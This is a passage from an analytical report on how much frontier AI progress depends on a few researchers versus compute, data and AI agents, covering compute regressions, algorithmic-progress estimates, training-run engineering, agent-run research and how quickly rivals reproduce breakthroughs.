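where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. Log-odds stretch the scale near 100 percent, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $c_i$ is training compute, at six operations per token for each weight. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models from one of three periods, so it captures methods that the whole field learned. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for all models from developer $j$, and Mertens and colleagues call it the developer's secret sauce. Whatever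 remains for the individual model goes into $\varepsilon_i$.

A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds. Because shared methods improved, a developer in the last period needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than in the first. Developer effects explain 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models in the main results, and up to 34 percent in some subsets. Models from the same company also differ widely. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

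For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, which is 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew about 5,000-fold. The contributions of compute and of shared methods are therefore

$$0.79\times\log_{10}5000\approx 2.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.79\times\log_{10}7.5\approx 0.7 .$$

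Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise of 2.5, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds another 0.3. GPT-4.5 did poorly for a model with its compute, date and developer, which takes off 1.3. The parts differ from the total by 0.1 because of rounding.

The 80 to 90 percent is compute's share of each model's score (77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5), not of the increase between them. The figure also applies only to the strongest models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the differences, and compute, date and developer together leave nearly half unexplained. Methods contributed much more among weaker models. By the end of the period, a major developer could reach a score of 15 percent with a fiftieth of the compute it had taken at the start.

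### Checking the compute figures

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of $10^{27.6}$ operations, and they warn that such estimates are very uncertain. Their figure looks too high. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, a typical rate, they did between $1.2\times10^{26}$ and $5.6\times10^{26}$ operations, which is 7 to 32 times less. If the slope stays at 0.79, compute then contributes between 1.7 and 2.3 instead of 2.9. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also disappears, because the model probably used much less compute than the outside estimate assumed.

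Llama 2 is also an odd starting point. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was clearly better, four months earlier, in March 2023. So the 5,000-fold increase includes the gap between a good open model and the frontier of 2023.

The slope depends on which models the regression includes. For the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and a 5,000-fold increase would add 1.7. This correction overlaps with the one for GPT-4.5, since overstating the compute of the largest models also flattens the slope, so it would be wrong to apply both in full. With either correction, compute explains roughly 70 to 90 percent of the rise rather than all of it.

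Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. In that version, the best model is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and compute still makes the largest contribution, 1.5. But they enter V3's compute as $10^{25.8}$ operations, which can't be right. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. To do $10^{25.8}$ operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about three times its maximum speed.

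This is probably because the calculation counts all of V3's 671 billion weights, although the model uses only about 37 billion per token. That would overstate V3's compute 18-fold and credit compute with about 1.0 of log-odds that belongs to DeepSeek's methods. Correcting this would leave compute with about 0.5. The error may also explain why DeepSeek, which is famous for doing a lot with few chips, comes out as only 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer, while Microsoft comes out as 60 times as efficient. Microsoft's Phi models probably raise its figure, because it trained them largely on synthetic data and the calculation doesn't count the compute of the larger models that produce such data.

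### Why a large compute share doesn't make people unimportant

Even if the compute figures were all correct, the coefficient on compute would include the effect of anything that tends to come with compute, such as good researchers. The developer term removes only advantages that a company has throughout the period, so the coefficient would still include the effect of hiring better people while buying more chips, which several companies did.

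Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) that research on model design contributed mainly by making larger runs work. As models and clusters grow, calculations become unstable, memory runs out and training slows drastically, and much of the research consisted of removing such obstacles. In the regression, the benefit of that work appears as a benefit of compute. The data include only released models, so they leave out any company that spent heavily on a run it couldn't keep stable. The slope of 0.79 therefore measures the return on compute for developers who knew how to use it.

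Individual researchers can affect the period term too. Methods reach the rest of the field partly because, as Epoch AI notes, researchers gossip and change employers. If a few people carry a method from one company to the next, the regression attributes the result to shared progress rather than to any developer's staff.

The study also leaves out the biggest change of method in these years. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use when answering. They say that including the ten makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. Later models make the omission more important. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* discusses a flagship that OpenAI trained with less compute than its predecessor. Anyone predicting performance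 from training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes that OpenAI was dismayed to find the huge GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Compute mattered here too, though not in the final run, because researchers probably used a great many chips to find the better method. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to about \$9 billion in 2025.

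None of this shows that a few hundred people are essential. If anything, the 41-fold spread counts against the small-pool view, because a company with the same famous researchers throughout produced models of very unequal efficiency. Some of the spread comes from models that developers tuned for purposes other than this test, and some may reflect differences between teams within a company, which the data can't show.

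### How fast methods improve, and whether the gains need scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress also come from comparing released models. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho co-wrote, put the rate at threefold a year, so the same result takes a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. Other central estimates run up to 20-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found over a little more than a year and a half is equivalent to about 3.5-fold a year.

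Ho himself finds the high rates suspicious. A tenfold gain each year would have made developers a million times more efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models don't look that different in design.

To find the source of such gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern methods from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most methods reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that the transformer replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

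But when Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated it to 2023 compute budgets and got a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data as Chinchilla's developers did added another factor of 3.7, and everything else Gundlach's team counted added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400 (the team reports 3,360), or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the total.

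If that is right, a couple of ideas produced most of the measured progress, and the many smaller ones added little. This fits the view that rare insights matter, but both ideas have been public for years, so they can't be what makes today's leading researchers hard to replace. Their value also kept growing without further discoveries, because companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all share one extra improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The series seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after the first model when compared with ordinary transformers.

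However, the extrapolation is very long. The largest LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations, and the compute budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a negligible effect in a test for gains that grow with scale. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope on compute rose slightly between periods, but the rise could not be distinguished from chance.

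There is also another way to read the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large scale and gives an extreme version of the idea:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T ,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ training compute. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$, and after that the developer needs more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, they would look for other methods, and the historical record may understate what they would find.

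Ho thinks that better data explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Meta's Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, whereas Qwen3, a later Chinese model, learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Patel and Han tested the idea by combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for the newer designs. Their runs were tiny, at most $10^{19}$ operations, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without harm. If data matter this much at the frontier too, the result favours the large-pool view, because a team can improve a dataset by patiently testing one filter after another.

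It is less clear who can find the big ideas. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, Josephson and his colleagues got a combined 3.5-fold gain from methods that work at any size, while the largest advances in the literature, with gains of 10- to 50-fold, needed a lot of compute to show their value. A researcher without that compute could discard a great idea because it looked mediocre. By contrast, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two findings are compatible if people can often invent a method with little compute but need large experiments to learn how good it is. In that case many people could supply ideas, and the few with access to large clusters would decide which ones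 the field adopts.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

In June and July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 researchers about what held their work back (*Compute Survey 2022*). More named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success, as a priority for extra money and as a limit on which projects they took on. But those who used the most compute worried more about not having enough, and most respondents did nothing like frontier training. Micah Musser, the survey's lead author, wanted AI commentators to make policy proposals that respond to the whole field and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". This report is about those anomalous models, so the survey is now mostly of historical interest.

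Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated from companies' behaviour how well compute can replace researchers. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but the same calculation applies to people. They assume that research effort depends on research compute $K$ and labour $L$ as follows:

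$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} .$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of compute and researchers. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a company short of researchers can make do with more compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits progress. If companies choose the cheapest mix, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises the amount of compute per employee by $\sigma$ percent. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate $\sigma$ from wages, chip prices and staff numbers.

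Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But as frontier models grow, an experiment of useful size needs more compute. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero neither input can replace the other.

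Suppose that researchers and compute start out as equal inputs with equal weights, and a developer loses half its researchers. If $\sigma$ is 2.58, research effort falls by 27 percent, and the developer can make up the loss with 62 percent more compute. If $\sigma$ is zero, research effort falls by half, and extra compute doesn't help. The estimate of zero would fit the small-pool view, provided that researchers are the scarcer input. If experiments are scarcer, as Epoch AI's account of compute-intensive research suggests, a company could lose some researchers without slowing down.

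The data aren't good enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, but the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies respond when those experiments become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

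These estimates also count every employee as the same amount of labour, and their headcounts don't separate researchers from operations and product staff. Even with a perfect estimate of this kind, a developer could predict the effect of losing a tenth of its workforce, but not of losing the ten people who choose its experiments.

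## Which skill is scarce: ideas or large-scale training engineering

People who hold the small-pool view usually treat at least three rare skills as one. Some researchers invent methods, some choose which methods to use in the next large training run, and others keep that run working on tens of thousands of chips. A developer could have too few of one group and plenty of the others, and AI systems are taking over the three kinds of work at different speeds.

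Inventing new methods requires the least equipment. In 2017 Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, and they trained their largest model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips. A good doctoral student could practice that kind of work. Learning to choose among ideas requires access to larger experiments, and learning to operate large training runs requires access to the cluster itself. By this reasoning, the people who operate large runs should be the rarest, and the early records suggest that they once were.

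### What goes wrong in a large run

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, in late 2021 and published an unusually frank logbook of the run. In the accompanying paper, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that hardware failures on 992 chips forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and they estimate that there were more than 70 automatic restarts as well. The team also replaced over 100 machines, nearly as many as the 124 eight-chip machines in the cluster. One fault can stop the whole run because every chip must finish its share of a calculation before any chip can start the next. When a chip fails, the run goes back to the last saved checkpoint and repeats the lost work.

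Training can become numerically unstable even when the hardware is working. In a loss spike, the model's error suddenly jumps and may never come back down. Part of the problem is that training uses 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster but which have a narrow range. Very small values round to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor to keep them in range, and lowers the factor when other values get too big. When the loss diverged on OPT-175B, the factor tended to crash towards zero. The engineers would return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

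A model can suddenly get worse during training even when the data isn't bad in itself. Google's team saw about 20 spikes in the model's error while training PaLM, which has 540 billion weights (Chowdhery et al., 2022). They restarted from roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, and the spike didn't return. When they fed the skipped batches to the model from a different checkpoint, there was no spike either. The spikes came from combining particular data with a particular state of the model, so nobody could have found the cause by reading the text. The team could get past the spikes but didn't know why those combinations caused them.

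Serious faults in a training run can occur without triggering an alarm. In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025, OpenAI staff described several errors that seemed unrelated but all came from one rare bug in an ordinary function for adding up numbers, which hardly anyone on the team had suspected.

Meta's later report on Llama 3 (Dubey and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly software can take over this kind of work, which seems to need a few veteran engineers. The largest Llama 3 model trained on up to about 16,000 chips, and in 54 days the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. About 78 percent of them were confirmed or suspected hardware problems. But the chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and the run needed significant manual intervention only three times. Per chip, manual interventions had fallen more than a hundredfold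 since OPT-175B, though the two counts are defined differently.

Meta had also made the run easier by choosing a plain design over a more efficient but less stable one. The report mentions few loss spikes and none that needed intervention, so skill in choosing a design can partly replace skill in fixing problems during training.

Hardware failures become a problem again at the next scale up. If chips failed at the Llama 3 rate, a run on 100,000 of them would stop every half hour, and somebody would have to build better recovery tools. Once those tools exist, the same run needs far fewer people. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, Sam Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had helped lead GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people, while GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. That small team would have OpenAI's software and everything the company had learned since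 GPT-4, so the guess doesn't apply to newcomers. It does suggest that operating skill is scarce mainly at the largest current scale, and that much of it is built into the tools within a couple of years.

### What contributor lists can and can't show

The transformer paper has eight authors. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 report credited about 280 people and Google's first Gemini report more than 900. The Llama 3 report credits more than 500. By 2025, the Gemini 2.5 report named nearly 3,300, about 400 times as many as the transformer paper. That ratio overstates the difference in talent required, because the later reports cover products that handle images, sound and dozens of languages, and they credit people who worked on evaluation, safety and deployment.

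The contributor list for GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, is the most informative because it gives job titles. It names 18 core contributors to pretraining. Going by the titles, about 11 of them worked on machines, speed, software or correctness, five on architecture and optimisation, and two on data, so engineers outnumbered designers by about two to one. The engineering titles include "uptime and stability lead" and "hardware correctness lead", and the list also has a category for "training run babysitting".

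Eight developers with core groups of that size would have 144 such people in total, close to the "sub-150" whom David Luan would trust with a giant compute budget. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the suspicion that he is counting senior positions rather than all the people who could fill them.

However, a contributor list shows how much labour a job took, not how hard the people were to replace. A developer might find eleven new engineers within a month but never replace the one person who knew which idea to drop. These lists hardly mention choosing between ideas. The closest credit on GPT-4's list is a single title, "overall lead", held by Jakub Pachocki.

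"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" defines core contributors as people who worked on the model for at least two thirds of the project, and ordinary contributors as those who worked on it for at least a fifth. By that measure, someone who ran routine tests all year would be core, but someone who fixed a fatal instability in two weeks wouldn't qualify. The Gemini report lists authors in random order within each role. Companies have a reason to be vague about who did what, since headhunters look for candidates in author lists, as 华尔街见闻 describes.

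Short author lists understate how many people a result required. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, lists eight authors and describes their contributions in a footnote. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older recurrent design with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer contributed several of the central mechanisms. Others tuned "countless" variants, and two spent long days building a new software library, without which the team would have tested fewer ideas. The list also leaves out the thousands of people whose earlier work the team relied on, including the engineers who wrote Google's machine learning framework, the chip designers at Nvidia and the researchers who had invented attention three years earlier.

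### What AI systems already do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into production at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and the company calls it conservative because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic admits. Its typical engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

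A second figure, from September, covers Anthropic's research and development as a whole. Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level below full autonomy, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous. It based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check.

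OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

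Both companies sell these systems and measured themselves, so their results call for some caution. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, criticised the staff survey's sample size and framing, among other things. In a later survey, from March, the median research employee reported producing about four times as much with AI as without. But people can produce much more without the whole project speeding up as much. By August, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

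Agents have made the clearest progress in keeping training runs going. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, work that the company estimates would normally take two or three days. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) covers a second OpenAI report, from November 2026, which gives success rates by type of work. Agents completed 79 percent of the run-monitoring tasks that researchers gave them, but only 35 percent of launches of training runs and 25 percent of coding tasks for inference, the software that produces a model's answers. Researchers choose what to delegate, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents would do on the tasks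 researchers keep. Still, monitoring a run overnight no longer requires a veteran engineer.

In one survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. A larger survey asked 101 staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its compute. The question was hypothetical, so respondents may have overstated how many colleagues they would give up. But if the answers are even roughly sincere, they would find it easier to do without many of their colleagues than without the tools.

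Some of those colleagues also taught newcomers. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped the sessions. If Luan is right that people learn this work by sitting next to those who already know it, agents may be taking away some of that training. They may also help newcomers learn faster by answering questions that used to require an experienced colleague. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

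### Where the agents fail

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separated engineering from judgement more cleanly than either company did. The study gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training set. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

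The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the project's members, since nine of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, so they didn't fail for lack of initial ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections that the humans later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and never started again. They treated fatal flaws as about as important as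 minor complaints. A second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The models are no longer the best available. But newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

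In other tests, agents have easily beaten people. Anthropic asked them to work out how a weak model could best supervise a stronger one. Performance on this problem has a measurable floor and ceiling, and two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the two in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about \$18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

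Agents seem to do best when they can quickly measure their progress with a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development is like this. Developers have plenty of scores, starting with the training loss. But the people who choose must decide which small-scale scores to trust before an expensive run, and neither experiment shows agents doing this well.

### Whether judgement gets scarcer or cheaper

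Automation could make the people who set research direction more valuable. Suppose that setting a project's direction takes five days, carrying it out takes 95, and agents make the second part ten times faster. The project now takes 14.5 days instead of 100, and direction-setting has grown from 5 percent of the time to 34 percent. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't get the total below five days, because the part that hasn't sped up limits the whole (Amdahl's law). Anthropic says that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, as we'd expect if choosing among ideas has become the bottleneck.

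The same arithmetic makes most researchers less necessary. Someone who used to direct and carry out one project in 100 days could now direct 20 in the same time. If compute limits how many projects a company can run, it needs fewer directors and can keep only the best. Fewer people would then determine the pace of progress, each with more influence over it.

But Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire. Its main evidence comes from 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. The best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

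But Anthropic reports in a footnote that at 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a model wins 64 percent of the time when the person goes wrong and 20 percent when the person chooses well, it would beat the person overall only if the person went wrong more than two thirds of the time. Still, the trend is upward, and it agrees with *TasteVal*, in which the best model already designs small experiments better than the human baseline.

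The November report contains the most direct evidence on who has the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. In post-training and safety monitoring, researchers still attributed every idea to people. These are the recollections of a few employees, and two releases are too few to establish a trend, but the accounts bear directly on the small-pool view, which holds that only a few hundred people can supply ideas for pretraining.

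For now the first reading fits better. In 2026 agents can do much of the engineering and propose sensible ideas, but they are poor at telling which results deserve a large bet. That makes good judgement more valuable than it was two years ago, and experience of running clusters less valuable. This may not last. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that they were better than the models at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would remain true for long. According to Axios, some top researchers think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out. Some of these researchers, who know the models better than almost anyone, are taking the money now.

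## How quickly rivals reproduce breakthroughs

Rivals have usually matched frontier breakthroughs within months, and they now do so faster than in the early 2020s. This speed is only weak evidence that the discoverers were replaceable, and so only weak evidence against the small-pool view, because matching a known result is much easier than finding it first. The field's pace depends on how long an idea would have taken without its inventors, which is hard to infer from how quickly rivals copied it.

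### Six cases

How long a rival took to reproduce a breakthrough depends on what counts as a comparable result. Developers mostly test their own models and choose the tests. Better measures exist for recent models. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own evaluations.

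| Breakthrough | Comparable result elsewhere | Gap | Measure of "comparable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs, August 2021) | 14 months | Similar scores in AI21's own tests |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, February 2024) | 12 months | Higher score on Epoch AI's index |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 4 months | DeepSeek reported scores close to o1's in mathematics and coding |
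| R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | QwQ-32B (Alibaba, March 2025) | 1.5 months | Alibaba reported scores close to R1's |
| Claude Opus 4.6's cyber skills (Anthropic, February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, June 2026), the best open model | 4 months | Similar results in CAISI's and AISI's cyber tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills (Anthropic, April 2026) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | under a month | AISI counted both among the largest jumps it had observed |

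The GPT-3 gap probably overstates how long rivals needed. DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model, in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't announce it for another year. The GPT-4 gap is how long it took a rival to overtake the model, which is harder than matching it. Google claimed in December 2023 that its unreleased Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most tests, which would make the gap nine months. Open developers took longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks.

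Rivals may have taken anywhere from two weeks to 14 months to reproduce o1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model after ten weeks and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek's R1 came after four months, although it still hadn't fully caught up on WeirdML. But Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, so rivals may have had a hint 14 months before R1. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

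The June 2026 case has the same problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on cyber tasks, but overall matched only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old.

The gaps may have shrunk for reasons largely unrelated to the difficulty of the ideas. In 2020, few companies were willing to pay for a model of GPT-3's size. By 2024, several had large clusters and good base models, and they could add reasoning through further training. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

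### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Seventeen other models then led in turn up to June 2026, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest was o1's, at 98 days.

A company can stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out two weeks before Gemini. In the June scores, Gemini was behind because Epoch AI had recalculated the index. Frequent small releases also shorten the median lead, whether or not anybody is copying.

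Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to how fast capability spreads beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI matched each day's best open model to the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly ahead of it. It counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of resampled benchmark results. That test is generous, and the lag is six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true lag may be longer.

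Estimates from later in 2026 range from three to nine months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made, so measuring all models with a single set is a mistake.

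Part of any lag is training time. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new model might still need three months to train its own. A four-month lag would then leave about one month to work out the method. That is very little time to rediscover an idea, which suggests that most of these companies are getting help.

### Why fast copying is weak evidence

Commentators often use fast copying to argue that a technological lead won't last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that governments shouldn't give up safety rules for such a brief advantage. Mertens and colleagues think that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. Fast copying is reasonable evidence for both claims, but they are about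 who is ahead, and neither implies that somebody else would have made the original discovery.

Knowing that something works saves a lot of time. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, and its best example comes from biology. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design, but because they knew that the problem was solvable and roughly what kind of design had solved it, they could ignore most of the alternatives. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute.

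Developers of language models have often had more published information to work from. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's dimensions, training settings and data mix, and Meta later used the paper as the template for OPT-175B. OpenAI published much less about o1, but it did say that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that results improved with more computation, both in training and when answering.

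Sometimes the people who catch up with a lab helped build its earlier models. Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake GPT-4, came from Anthropic, whose founders include Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and several of his co-authors. They left OpenAI before it trained GPT-4, so they can't have brought its recipe with them. But they already had experience building frontier models, so their success fits fairly well with the view that a small pool of researchers sets the pace.

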